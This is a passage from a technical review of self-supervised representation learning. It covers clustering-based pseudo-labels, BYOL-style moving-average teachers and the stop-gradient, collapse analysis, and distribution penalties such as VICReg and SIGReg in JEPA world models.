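The last column helps to explain how a network can surpass its labels. When it predicts the label of a frame that isn't hidden, it only has to imitate k-means, including its mistakes, and with the MFCC labels the result was useless for recognising speech. For a hidden frame it has only the context, from which it can't predict many of the mistakes, so it may surpass its labels for the same reason that SALT's students surpass their teacher. Even so, label quality in the first network was best around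 the sixth of twelve layers and fell sharply in the last few, which Hsu and colleagues suspect had learned to copy the bad labels.

It is still uncertain how often to relabel the data. The speech model wav2vec 2.0 changes its labels at every weight update, while the later HuBERT keeps them for hundreds of thousands of updates. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) found that second-round models encoded more abstract linguistic information than wav2vec 2.0 after the same total training. Keeping the labels fixed may have helped, but so may starting each round with a fresh network. On photographs, SwAV and the retrained DeepCluster performed almost equally well, which suggests that the frequency of relabelling matters little there.

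### Clustering in recent models

Few recent vision models pause training to relabel a whole dataset, but many still assign balanced groups as they train. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) combines balanced grouping with masked prediction in a model called CAPI. A moving-average teacher receives the whole photograph, and a clustering step sorts its 196 patch vectors into 16,384 groups, using Sinkhorn–Knopp to keep the groups about equal in size. The encoder being trained receives only 69 of the patches, and a predictor predicts the groups of hidden patches.

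Training could still collapse in another way when the groups were equal in size. The predictor receives the position of each hidden patch, so if the groups depend on position alone, it can predict them without using the photograph's content. Darcet and colleagues saw position begin to outweigh content in the targets. They solved this by balancing the groups separately at each position, so that top-left patches, for example, are spread over all the groups and position doesn't help predict the group. This makes the assumption of equal sizes less realistic, since sky is more common at the top of photographs than at the bottom, but accuracy rose slightly.

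CAPI also directly tests whether groups make better targets than raw feature vectors. Predicting groups gave 81.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 79.3 for predicting the vectors, where training started well but soon deteriorated. These scores come from a probe that learns how to combine the patches before classifying, so they are not comparable with scores from linear probes. In longer runs on ImageNet alone, CAPI scored 82.9, against 80.1 for a newer version of data2vec and 79.4 for MAE. With DINOv2's training images it reached 83.8, still below the 87.4 of DINOv2 itself, which has more than three times as many weights.

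DINOv2 uses the same balancing step, Sinkhorn–Knopp, and can apply it to both its whole-image and its patch targets, according to *DecoDINO* (2025), which builds on the model. The original DINO used a simpler step, centring, which subtracts each output's average before turning the outputs into probabilities. *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering* (2026) argues that centring approximates dividing each group's probability by the group's size, so it also favours groups that would otherwise be small. DINOv3 builds on DINOv2 and has up to 6.7 billion weights, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), a medical imaging paper.

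Separate rounds of relabelling remain common in speaker verification, where a system checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The review *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) reports that these methods give the best results on this task but take more compute to train. *Enhancing BEST-RQ Pseudo-Label Quality through Online Refinement for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes refining labels as HuBERT does, but within a single training run. The method adjusts the labels during training so that moments with similar vectors in an intermediate layer also receive similar labels.

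### Errors that confirm themselves

The equal-partition constraint has proved less harmful than one might expect, given that real categories are rarely equal in size. In a test of SeLa on CIFAR-10, removing 10 per cent of one class, 20 per cent of the next, and so on lowered the linear-probe score from 79.8 to 77.2 per cent. The score for training with human labels fell further, from 90.2 to 86.8 per cent. SeLa used 128 groups for the ten classes, so a common class could occupy more groups than a rare one. With about as many groups as classes, the constraint would force unlike photographs into the same group.

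There is no general rule for the number of groups. DeepCluster did best with 10,000 groups on a dataset with 1,000 categories, and SeLa with 3,000. CAPI's ImageNet score rose from 73.8 per cent with 1,024 groups to 81.7 with 32,768. Patches probably need more groups than whole photographs because they vary more. DeepCluster's designers chose their number by testing on labelled photographs, so human labels influenced the method even though the network never trained on them. In speaker verification, the program has to estimate how many people are speaking.

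Dependence on the starting features is a more serious problem, because alternation can make a bad start permanent. Suppose a network describes each of four photographs by two numbers, one for shape (0 for a dog, 4 for a bus) and one for brightness (0 for dark, 1 for bright), with one photograph for each combination. If the first groups are "dark" and "bright", their centres are (2, 0) and (2, 1). Every photograph is already closest to its own group's centre, so k-means stops there, with a total squared error of 16. Grouping the photographs into dogs and buses would reduce the error to 1. Training on the dark and bright labels would then strengthen the brightness feature, and the next round would separate the same groups more clearly.

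DeepCluster had a similar problem with colour. When it trained on ordinary colour photographs, most of its first-layer filters responded only to colour, which helps little in recognising objects, so its designers removed colour from the images before training. Random changes to crops or brightness also make an unwanted feature useless for predicting the labels, but somebody has to know which features are unwanted. Korchinski and colleagues could prove that repeated clustering finds the right groups only because, in their artificial grammar, the simplest regularities always led to the next level.

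In some data, the simplest regularities are useful from the start. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *ConCL* that even a randomly initialised network could group meaningful regions in microscope images of tissue, and could improve by learning from those groups. They attribute this to the images' rich low-level patterns, since texture often distinguishes one tissue from another. Texture and colour are less reliable for identifying objects such as dogs and buses in photographs.

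Some methods try to remove wrong labels before the network learns them. In speaker verification, recordings with wrong labels tend to have a higher loss early in training, so Loss Gated Learning discards recordings whose loss is above a fixed threshold. This works for scattered mistakes, but it would not remove the dark and bright groups, because their labels are consistent and a network would learn them easily.

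## Predicting a slowly updated copy of the model

Clustering methods turn a model's features into group numbers before training on them. One can skip the groups and train one network to predict another's output vectors, even when the other network has never learned anything. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, froze a network with random weights and found that a linear probe on its features scored 1.4 per cent on ImageNet. They then trained a second network to predict the frozen network's outputs, and a probe on the second network scored 18.8 per cent. (The 12 per cent mentioned earlier for untrained features came from a different network and a nonlinear classifier.)

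A meaningless target can teach something because the two networks receive different views of the same photograph, which are copies with different random crops and colour changes. Let $h$ be the frozen network, $v$ the view that the student receives and $v'$ the other view. The target splits into two parts,

$$h(v') = s + n,$$

where $s$ is the average of $h$ over all views of that photograph and $n$ is the deviation caused by this particular crop and colouring. The student cannot predict $n$, because a program chose the two views independently. Its best prediction is therefore the average of $s$ given $v$. If the photograph determined only a tenth of the variance of the random network's outputs, nine tenths of what a probe received from that network would be noise, but the student would learn to leave that noise out. The target is also fixed, so the student cannot collapse. But it gets little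 training signal for anything that the random network has scrambled beyond recognition.

Grill and colleagues reasoned that the improved network could serve as the target for training a third, the third for a fourth, and so on. Their method, BYOL, does this gradually by moving the target network slightly toward the network being trained at every step.

### The BYOL algorithm

BYOL has a student with weights $\theta$ and a teacher with weights $\xi$. Each has an encoder followed by a small network, the projector, that reduces the representation to 256 numbers. Only the student has a predictor, $q$. Each training step goes as follows:

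1. A program makes two views, $v$ and $v'$, of each photograph in a batch.
2. The student turns $v$ into the vector $z_\theta$, and the predictor turns that into a guess, $q(z_\theta)$.
3. The teacher turns $v'$ into the target, $z'_\xi$.
4. The program rescales both vectors to length 1 and measures the squared distance between them, which depends only on the angle:

$$L = 2 - 2\,\frac{q(z_\theta)\cdot z'_\xi}{\|q(z_\theta)\|\,\|z'_\xi\|}.$$

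5. It swaps the two views, computes the loss again and adds the two results.
6. Gradient descent changes $\theta$ to lower the total. A stop-gradient on the target keeps this step from changing $\xi$.
7. The teacher moves slightly towards the student:

$$\xi \leftarrow \tau\,\xi + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

The main runs started with $\tau = 0.996$, which makes the teacher roughly an average of the student's last 250 versions. Grill and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 1 during training, so the teacher was almost frozen by the end. They then kept only the student's encoder. With a standard ResNet-50 as the encoder, a linear probe scored 74.3 per cent, compared with 76.5 for the same architecture trained on human labels and 78.9 for one trained on labels with a stronger recipe.

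The choice of $\tau$ matters greatly at the extremes. These scores come from shorter runs of 300 passes:

| $\tau$ | What the teacher is | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random starting network | 18.8 |
| 0.999 | An average over about 1,000 steps | 69.8 |
| 0.99 | An average over about 100 steps | 72.5 |
| 0.9 | An average over about 10 steps | 68.4 |
| 0 | The current student | 0.3 |

When Grill and colleagues kept the slow teacher but removed the predictor, the network also collapsed, scoring 0.2 per cent. The loss does not rule out a constant output, and they could offer only a hypothesis about why BYOL avoids it. Their hypothesis assumes that the predictor is always close to the best possible one, so that the loss is roughly the variance in the target that the student's output leaves unexplained. If the student and teacher were trained jointly to reduce this loss, they could do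 so by making the target less varied. In BYOL the student cannot change the target, and discarding information from its own output can only leave more of the target unexplained.

### Stop-gradient in the one-number model

The model with one encoder weight $w$ and one predictor weight $p$ shows the effect of the stop-gradient exactly. The loss is still the average of $(pwx - wy)^2$, but gradient descent now treats the target $wy$ as a fixed number $t$. The gradient for the encoder is

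$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(pwx-t)\,px\big] = 2pw(p-r),$$

where $r$ is again the correlation between the visible and hidden parts. This gradient is zero at the best predictor, $p=r$, so $w$ stops shrinking. Without the stop-gradient it would be $2w(1-r^2)$ at the same point, and $w$ would shrink towards zero.

When the predictor is not at its best value, $w$ does move. It grows if $p$ is positive but smaller than $r$, and shrinks if $p$ is larger. What happens in the end depends on how quickly the predictor corrects itself. Its own gradient is $2w^2(p-r)$. If the predictor's step size is $k$ times the encoder's and both are small, the quantity $kw^2-p^2$ stays constant during training. When $p$ reaches $r$, the encoder's weight therefore satisfies

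$$w_{\text{end}}^2 = w_0^2 - \frac{p_0^2-r^2}{k}.$$

Suppose $r=0.8$, $w_0=1$ and the predictor starts too large, at $p_0=1.5$. With $k=10$, the encoder ends at $w=0.92$, a small drop. With $k=1$, the right-hand side is negative, so $w$ reaches zero before the predictor reaches its best value. The stop-gradient alone therefore doesn't guarantee that this model avoids collapse, because the predictor also has to learn fast enough.

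Experiments on real networks support this. Removing the slow teacher had caused collapse, but when Grill and colleagues also raised the predictor's learning rate, the probe reached 66.5 per cent accuracy. Using the best linear predictor for each batch instead gave 52.5 per cent. Raising the learning rates of both the predictor and the projector, which removed part of the predictor's speed advantage, gave only about 25 per cent.

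SimSiam, Chen and He's method that needed a stop-gradient to avoid collapse, is in effect BYOL with $\tau=0$. It worked even though the BYOL run at that setting had failed, so a slow teacher is evidently not essential. A slow teacher may help mainly by giving the predictor more time to adjust to each change in the target, as Grill and colleagues suspected.

### What the theory proves

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this argument to representations with many features. They considered an environment with a finite number of states, such as the squares of a board. A matrix $\Phi$ has a row for each state and a column for each feature, and the vector $x$, with a single 1, picks out the current state. A matrix $P$ predicts the features of the next state, $y$, with the error

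$$e = P^\top\Phi^\top x - \Phi^\top y.$$

Suppose that $P$ is the best linear predictor at every moment. As in any least-squares fit, the remaining error is then uncorrelated with the features used to make the prediction, so $\Phi^\top\mathbb{E}[xe^\top]=0$. With a stop-gradient on the target, the features change according to

$$\dot\Phi = -2\,\mathbb{E}[xe^\top]\,P^\top,$$

and multiplying by $\Phi^\top$ gives $\Phi^\top\dot\Phi=0$. It follows that $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes. This matrix contains the length of every feature and its overlap with every other feature. No feature can therefore shrink, and two different features cannot turn into copies of each other. The features can only rotate together.

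The features can also become more useful because of the direction in which they rotate. Tang and colleagues proved that training steadily increases a measure of how much the features reveal about what happens next, provided that all states are equally common and a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse move. The measure is highest when the features are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of transition probabilities, which are the patterns that best predict themselves one step later. When there is room for only a few features, training favours predictable ones, so a model with a stop-gradient can avoid total collapse and still fail to represent an important event that is hard to foresee, such as the pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

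Tang and colleagues tested both conditions on 100 random environments, starting with two features at right angles. The features drifted together when the researchers removed the stop-gradient, and also when they kept it but added noise to the predictor.

The proof does not cover the networks that people train. It assumes that each state has its own row of adjustable numbers. A neural network uses the same weights for every image, so an update for one photograph changes the representation of others. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps and a predictor that is always perfect. Tang and colleagues observed partial collapse with steps of ordinary size, even in their small environments. Steady improvement also need not lead to the best features. In one of their two-state examples, training that starts near the worse eigenvector never reaches the better one. When moves are not equally likely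 in both directions, the measure can fall, which led them to propose a second representation that learns by predicting backwards in time.

Nor does the proof include a slow teacher. De Melo Costa and colleagues added one to a linear JEPA and asked whether features that are close to zero grow or die out. In the one-number model, let $w_a$ be the teacher's weight and $\beta$ the speed at which it follows the student. Apart from a constant factor in the step size,

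$$\dot w = -p^2w + pr\,w_a,\qquad \dot w_a=\beta(w-w_a).$$

The first term shrinks the encoder's weight, and the second pulls it up towards whatever the teacher still represents. De Melo Costa and colleagues call the two effects decay and drive. Their ratio is $\mu = pr/p^2 = r/p$, and the growth rate $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\lambda^2+(\beta+p^2)\lambda+\beta p^2(1-\mu)=0.$$

This equation has a positive solution only if $\mu>1$, whatever $\beta$ is. For example, with $r=0.8$ and $p=0.4$, the feature grows at a rate of 0.125 when $\beta=1$ and 0.009 when $\beta=0.01$. A slower teacher delays the escape from collapse but doesn't affect whether it happens. Doubling the predictor's weight $p$, however, halves $\mu$ and can turn growth into collapse. The initial value of $p$ matters because its gradient is proportional to $w^2$, so $p$ hardly changes while the encoder's output is small.

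De Melo Costa and colleagues found the predicted boundary in more than 800 versions of a JEPA for tabular data. But their analysis applies only near zero and assumes that the data and the predictor separate into independent directions. It also seems to conflict with BYOL's results, where accuracy was 72.5 or 0.3 per cent depending on the teacher's speed. This is probably because BYOL's predictor has to track an encoder that is already far from zero, a case the linear model does not describe.

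### iBOT and the problem of the tokenizer

BEiT needs a tokenizer taken from another model. In iBOT, Zhou and colleagues avoided this by using a slowly updated teacher as the tokenizer. For each patch, the teacher outputs probabilities over 8,192 categories, which have no predefined meaning and change as the teacher follows the student.

Zhou and colleagues arrived at this design by comparing two formulas. BEiT's loss compares the student's prediction for a hidden patch with the output of a frozen network. DINO's loss has the same form, but its target comes from a moving-average teacher and describes the whole photograph. Putting DINO's teacher into BEiT's formula gives the first of iBOT's two losses:

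$$L_{\text{patch}}=-\sum_{i\in M}P_\xi(u_i)\cdot\log P_\theta(\hat u_i).$$

Here $u$ is one view of a photograph, $\hat u$ is the same view with the patches in $M$ hidden, and $P_\theta$ and $P_\xi$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The second loss is DINO's, which compares the networks' summaries of two different views, $u$ and $v$:

$$L_{\text{image}}=-P_\xi(v)\cdot\log P_\theta(\hat u).$$

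The program adds the two losses, then adds the same losses computed with the views swapped. The same final layers produce the probabilities for patches and for whole photographs, so a category that helps recognise a dog can also describe a patch of its ear.

The patch loss does little to teach the model such categories, because the student and teacher receive the same view, with the same colours and lighting. The model learns them mainly from the image loss, which rewards agreement between different views. Without the image loss, iBOT's linear-probe score fell by more than half in the comparison described earlier, and its accuracy when each photograph was labelled by its nearest neighbours in the representation fell from 69.1 to 9.5 per cent. Combining DINO's image loss with BEiT's frozen tokens lowered DINO's linear-probe score from 72.5 to 62.7. The borrowed tokens evidently made the representation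 favour low-level detail, while iBOT's own changing tokens slightly improved it.

iBOT improves on DINO more for parts of an image than for the whole. When the classifier used only the patch the network weighted most, iBOT was 17.9 points more accurate than DINO, but the two differed by only 0.9 points when the classifier used the summary of the whole image. With a linear classifier that assigns a category to every pixel, iBOT scored 38.3, DINO 34.5 and BEiT 27.4.

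People still influence what the network learns by choosing how to alter the photographs. If both views keep their original colours, a network can often match them by colour alone. When Grill and colleagues used only crops, BYOL's score fell from 72.5 to 59.4 per cent. The score of SimCLR, a method that brings views of the same photograph together and pushes views of different photographs apart, fell from 67.9 to 40.3 per cent. They suggested that SimCLR needs only enough information to tell photographs apart, whereas BYOL gains by keeping whatever the teacher's output contains. But they acknowledged that their method depends on alterations designed for photographs, and that sound or text would need others.

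iBOT's result does not mean that every slow teacher needs altered views. I-JEPA learns good features without them. Its hidden blocks are large, so a model cannot fill them in by extending the nearest edges and colours, whereas Zhou and colleagues hid about 30 per cent of the patches in their comparison. Large hidden regions may therefore do some of the work that altered views do in iBOT.

### The DINO and V-JEPA families

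Both approaches have led to large current models. DINOv2 combines whole-image and patch targets as iBOT does, and DINOv3 builds on it.

V-JEPA applies I-JEPA's approach to video. *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (Adhikari, 2026) gives V-JEPA's loss as the average absolute difference between the prediction and the teacher's output, with a stop-gradient on the teacher. In that paper's small reproduction, $\tau$ was 0.99925, so the teacher averaged the student's weights over about 1,300 steps. The much larger V-JEPA 2 shows that a slowly updated teacher also works with millions of videos. However, SALT got slightly better results with a frozen teacher, so the teacher may not need to keep changing.

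These models can recognise what is in a video and still describe its individual regions poorly. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) aim to improve these regional descriptions, called dense features, which are needed for tasks like outlining an object. According to Adhikari, V-JEPA 2.1 extends the prediction loss to the visible context, adds training signals at intermediate layers, uses separate tokenizers for images and video, and increases the scale of training. The first change addresses a plausible weakness of the original loss. If the loss covers only hidden regions, the encoder's output for a visible region has to help predict the hidden ones, but it need not describe its own region well.

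Dense features can also deteriorate late in training. *Human-JEPA* (2026) reports that continuing to train a video JEPA on footage of people destroyed its dense features without any obvious sign, because the targets drifted along with the student. Tying the dense targets to the frozen starting model preserved the features, even though they had first been learned with a changing target. This deterioration resembles the late collapse that Korchinski and colleagues considered possible once a teacher provides no new information, although the change in training data could also explain it.

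### An early phase of useless features

Predicting a slowly updated copy of the model can also fail early in training. In 2026, *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* described a phase in which a JEPA's prediction loss falls rapidly while its features remain useless for other tasks. The phase lasted thousands of steps with both images and sensor readings.

The proposed explanation is that the teacher stays too close to the student. If the student's weights move by an amount $d$ in the same direction at every step, the moving average trails behind by

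$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,d,$$

which is about 249 steps' worth of movement for $\tau=0.996$. At the start, student and teacher are usually identical, and the distance between them takes time to build up. Until it does, the teacher's output contains almost nothing that the student does not already compute, so the student can match it without learning anything about the structure of the data. The model leaves this phase when the student's updates outpace the smoothing of the average. How soon that happens depends on $\tau$ and on the masking, since hiding more of the input makes the prediction less trivial.

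Smaller studies have reported the same pattern. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning Framework for Multivariate Time Series* (2026), which trained JEPAs on heart recordings, found that the loss dropped sharply, then rose again within a few passes through the data. The rise was a healthy sign, since a loss that stayed low indicated collapse. In *Diagnosing and Fixing Encoder Collapse in Tiny JEPA Code Transition Models*, a self-published study of a network with 1.1 million weights, training stalled after about 700 steps because the teacher followed the student too quickly, and nearly freezing the teacher solved the problem.

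Early collapse is not always temporary, although *Understanding Early Collapse* concludes that it is a passing phase and not a flaw in the objective. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), which trained on patient records, describes early collapse as irreversible. Two runs that skipped a warm-up phase fell below its collapse threshold within 2,250 steps of unlocking the encoder. In one, the vectors had mainly shrunk, to about a sixteenth of their normal size, and still extended in almost as many directions as before. This resembles the shrinking $w$ of the one-number model more than a loss of information. The linear analysis of De Melo Costa and colleagues allows for both outcomes, since a nearly collapsed model recovers when drive exceeds decay and otherwise stays collapsed.

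### Training without an objective

Many researchers are uneasy about a method that works only if training never reaches the minimum of its loss, where the solution is useless. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) says that preventing collapse through the training procedure instead of the objective "looks like a hack". Grill and colleagues, who introduced BYOL, suspected that its updates to the student and teacher together are not gradient descent on any loss.

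In the one-number model with a stop-gradient, one can prove this. If the updates followed the gradient of some function $F(w,p)$, then its slopes would be $2pw(p-r)$ in the direction of $w$ and $2w^2(p-r)$ in the direction of $p$. For any smooth function, differentiating the first slope by $p$ must give the same result as differentiating the second by $w$. But the results are

$$4wp-2wr\qquad\text{and}\qquad 4wp-4wr,$$

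which differ by $2wr$. They agree only if $w$ is zero or the hidden part is uncorrelated with the visible one, so no such function exists.

The method can make sense even though it lacks an objective. DeepCluster's two steps also lower different losses. Reinforcement learning has long trained programs to predict their own later predictions of reward, with the target held fixed in the same way, although Tang and colleagues point out that actual rewards tie those predictions to the outside world. In the idealised setting of their proof, each step improves a measure of how well the features predict what comes next, but this measure is not the loss that the computer calculates.

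The practical problems are more serious. Engineers cannot trust a falling loss, and they cannot compare two runs by their losses because each run has its own target. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) trains JEPAs on recordings of brain activity. Its program flags a run if the representations barely vary for 200 steps in a row. It also treats a loss below 0.001 within the first 500 steps as a warning, although in most of machine learning such a low loss would be a good sign.

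Adding explicit objectives does not always improve the model, at least at small scale. Adhikari tried 14 additions or changes to V-JEPA's loss, and ten lowered image-recognition accuracy by more than 5 points. He ran each version only once, and the unmodified model scored 24.9 per cent, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. Most of the changes were meant to improve motion features rather than prevent collapse. According to the EEG study, Mo and Tong found in 2024 that I-JEPA's moving-average teacher did not reliably prevent collapse to a constant output, and they added a penalty that keeps the representations varied.

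## Constraining how representations are distributed

A designer can also rule out collapse in the loss itself, so that a constant representation no longer gives the lowest value. In the one-number model, the encoder multiplies a brightness of variance 1 by $w$, so its output has variance $w^2$. With the predictor at its best value, adding a penalty for any variance other than 1 gives

$$L=w^2(1-r^2)+k(w^2-1)^2,$$

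where $k$ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest at

$$w^2=1-\frac{1-r^2}{2k}.$$

For $r=0.8$ and $k=1$, the encoder shrinks slightly and stops at $w^2=0.82$. Ordinary gradient descent on this loss can train both the encoder and the predictor, without a stop-gradient or a teacher.

The penalty prevents collapse only if $k$ exceeds $(1-r^2)/2$, which is 0.18 here and higher for features that are harder to predict. With $k=0.3$, the weight for the colour of the lawn ($r=0.95$) settles at $w^2=0.84$. The weight for the dog's open mouth ($r=0.3$) goes to zero, because $k$ would have to exceed 0.455 to prevent that.

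### Contrastive losses and VICReg

Contrastive learning prevents collapse by pushing the representations of different examples apart. The model has to pick the true target $z$ out of $K$ candidates $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and all the other candidates come from other examples. If $s$ measures the similarity of two vectors, $\hat z$ is the prediction and $\tau$ is a fixed number that sets how much differences in similarity count, the usual loss is

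$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(\hat z,z)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s(\hat z,z_j)/\tau}}.$$

If every example has the same representation, the model can only guess among the $K$ candidates, and the loss is $\log K$, or about 5.5 when $K$ is 256. SimCLR uses a loss of this kind. A drawback is that the loss also pushes apart the representations of photographs of two different dogs, because they count as different examples. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) uses a contrastive term in a world model, which raises the loss when the model gives high probability to outcomes taken from other examples.

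VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun published in 2021, penalises statistics of the whole batch instead of comparing examples. For a representation of $D$ numbers, its two terms against collapse are

$$L_{\text{var}}=\frac1D\sum_{i}\max\big(0,\,1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)}\big),\qquad L_{\text{cov}}=\frac1D\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)^2.$$

The variance term rises when the standard deviation of any number falls below 1. The covariance term rises when two numbers are correlated, so the network cannot satisfy the variance term by copying one feature into every position.

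A network can still satisfy both terms with redundant numbers. If $z_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, then $z_2=(z_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ also has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $z_1$. Both terms are then zero, although $z_2$ adds no information to $z_1$.

PLDM, a world model by Vlad Sobal and colleagues, builds on VICReg. Besides the prediction error, its loss has variance and covariance terms across examples, the same two terms over time, a term that keeps consecutive states similar, and a term for recovering the agent's actions. Each of these six additional terms has its own weight, so trying ten values of each weight in every combination would take a million training runs.

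### SIGReg, one direction at a time

Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun proposed a stricter penalty in 2025, in a method called LeJEPA. SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation, constrains the whole distribution of representations instead of just its variances and correlations. It pushes them towards an isotropic Gaussian, in which all the numbers are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, so that the vectors form a round cloud. Standard tests for a bell curve work on single numbers and scale badly to vectors with hundreds of them, so SIGReg tests one direction at a time:

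1. Draw $M$ random directions, each a vector $u$ of length 1.
2. Project the $N$ representations in the batch onto each direction, which turns each vector $z_n$ into one number, $h_n=u\cdot z_n$.
3. For each direction and a range of values of $t$, compute the average $\phi_N(t)=\frac1N\sum_n e^{ith_n}$.
4. Compare it with $e^{-t^2/2}$, its value for the standard bell curve, and add up the squared differences with weights $\omega(t)$:

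$$T=\int \omega(t)\,\big|\phi_N(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,dt.$$

5. Average $T$ over all the directions, and add a multiple of the result to the loss.

Steps 3 and 4 are the Epps–Pulley statistical test from 1983. Each $e^{ith_n}$ is a point on a circle of radius 1, at the angle $th_n$. If the representation has collapsed, all the points coincide and their average lies at distance 1 from the centre. If the $h_n$ follow the bell curve, the points spread around the circle and partly cancel when averaged. At $t=2$ the average then lies 0.135 from the centre, so a collapsed representation misses the required value by at least 0.86.

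Testing only the original axes would not be enough. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are always equal and both follow the bell curve, they pass on their own axes but fail along the diagonal between the axes, where the variance is 2, and at right angles to it, where the variance is 0. The redundant $z_2$ that satisfied VICReg also fails, because it never falls below −0.71 and so does not follow a bell curve.

Harald Cramér and Herman Wold showed in 1936 that testing every direction is enough. A distribution is fully determined by the averages $\mathbb{E}[e^{iv\cdot z}]$ for all vectors $v$. Any $v$ is a length $t$ times a direction $u$, so $v\cdot z=t(u\cdot z)$, and the average for $v$ is the one that step 3 computes for direction $u$ at $t$. If all the projections match the Gaussian, all the averages match, and so does the whole distribution. In practice a program tests finitely many directions on a finite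 batch, so the match is approximate.

Balestriero and LeCun argued that the isotropic Gaussian is the best target when nobody knows what the representation will later be used for. They hold the total variance fixed and assume that a simple method, such as linear regression or a nearest-neighbour search, will learn the later task from the frozen representation. The linear case is easy to check. Suppose a regression learns from $n$ labelled examples with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, using uncorrelated features with variances $v_i$. The total expected squared error in its coefficients is about

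$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\frac1{v_i}.$$

For two features with a total variance of 2, the sum of the reciprocals of their variances is 2 if the variances are equal and about 10.5 if they are 1.9 and 0.1. This favours equal variances but not specifically a Gaussian distribution; the argument for a Gaussian comes from a separate analysis of nearest-neighbour and kernel methods. If the task is known in advance, a representation that emphasises the relevant features could do better. The argument also does not determine which features of the data the representation should encode.

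### LeWorldModel

In March 2026, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used SIGReg to train a world model with only two loss terms:

$$L=\big\|\mathrm{Pred}(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

Here $z_t$ is the representation of the camera image at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $Z$ is the batch of representations. Both terms train the encoder directly. Maes and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ and 1,024 directions. The number of directions hardly affected the results, so only the weight $\lambda$ needs tuning.

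The encoder has about 5 million weights and the predictor about 10 million. The encoder turns each image into 192 numbers. Its last layer rescales every vector in a way that prevents the representations from becoming Gaussian, so Maes and colleagues added a small network after that layer to make the encoder work with SIGReg. The model trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, using recorded images and actions but no rewards.

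A program that plans towards a goal image, as DINO-WM does, draws 300 random action sequences and keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes. It then draws new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats the process 10 or 30 times, depending on the task.

Maes and colleagues compared the model with PLDM and DINO-WM on four simulated tasks. It did better than both at pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T) and moving a two-jointed arm into a given pose (Reacher). On Push-T, its success rate was 18 per cent higher than PLDM's, and it beat DINO-WM even when DINO-WM also received readings of the agent's position. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm, and both older models did better in Two-Room, where a dot has to pass through a door.

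LeWorldModel also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, taking less than a second. It is faster because it represents an image with about 200 times fewer vectors. The Gaussian penalty doesn't explain the speedup, since PLDM plans about as fast without it.

The comparison with PLDM has a weakness. Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations of PLDM's weights on Push-T and used the single best combination for all tasks, whereas PLDM's developers had tuned the weights for each environment. The chosen combination also gave zero weight to the action-recovery term, which later work found to be important.

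Two-Room is the simplest of the four tasks, so LeWorldModel's poor result there is surprising. Maes and colleagues suspect that the scene, in which the main variable is a dot's position, varies in too few ways to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. But a linear probe could read the dot's position from LeWorldModel's representations as accurately as from PLDM's, with a correlation of 0.996 for both. Since the representations contained the position, the fault must lie in the predictor or in how the representation arranges positions. The planner relies on straight-line distances between representations, which a probe does not test.

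In the cube task, the representations of LeWorldModel and PLDM lacked some information about the gripper's rotation. A nonlinear probe's estimates of the rotation had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values when it used DINO-WM's frozen features, but only 0.21 when it used LeWorldModel's representations and 0.12 when it used PLDM's.

### Features that vanish from a healthy distribution

A constraint on the distribution controls how much a representation varies but not what makes it vary. Suppose that the encoder has room for one number, and a penalty fixes its variance at 1. If the number encodes the colour of the lawn, the prediction error is $1-0.95^2$, or about 0.10. If it encodes whether the dog's mouth is open, the error is 0.91. Both choices satisfy the penalty, so training keeps the colour because its error is lower.

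Even with extra room, an encoder may record only what differs between video clips and stays fixed within them, as with the walls in the two-room experiment of Terver and colleagues. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) point out in *H-JEPA* that such a solution is always available when the penalty depends only on the overall distribution. For example, an encoder could assign each background a random vector from the Gaussian and ignore everything that moves. Byrd and colleagues may have observed a case of this when the representation lost the robot arm after they added sliding rectangles to the camera image.

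*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with simple games whose features were all known. Its version of Pong has a fast ball, two bats that the agent controls and a slowly changing score. The researchers trained each model on 10 million short episodes, then trained a nonlinear probe to read each feature from the representation of a single image. In the table, 0 is a perfect reading and 1 is no better than guessing the average. The last column averages four features of a golf game.

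| Model | Ball | Bats | Score | Golf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.776 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 0.763 |
| LeWorldModel, modified and tuned | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.299 |
| Action recovery alone | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.727 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.061 |

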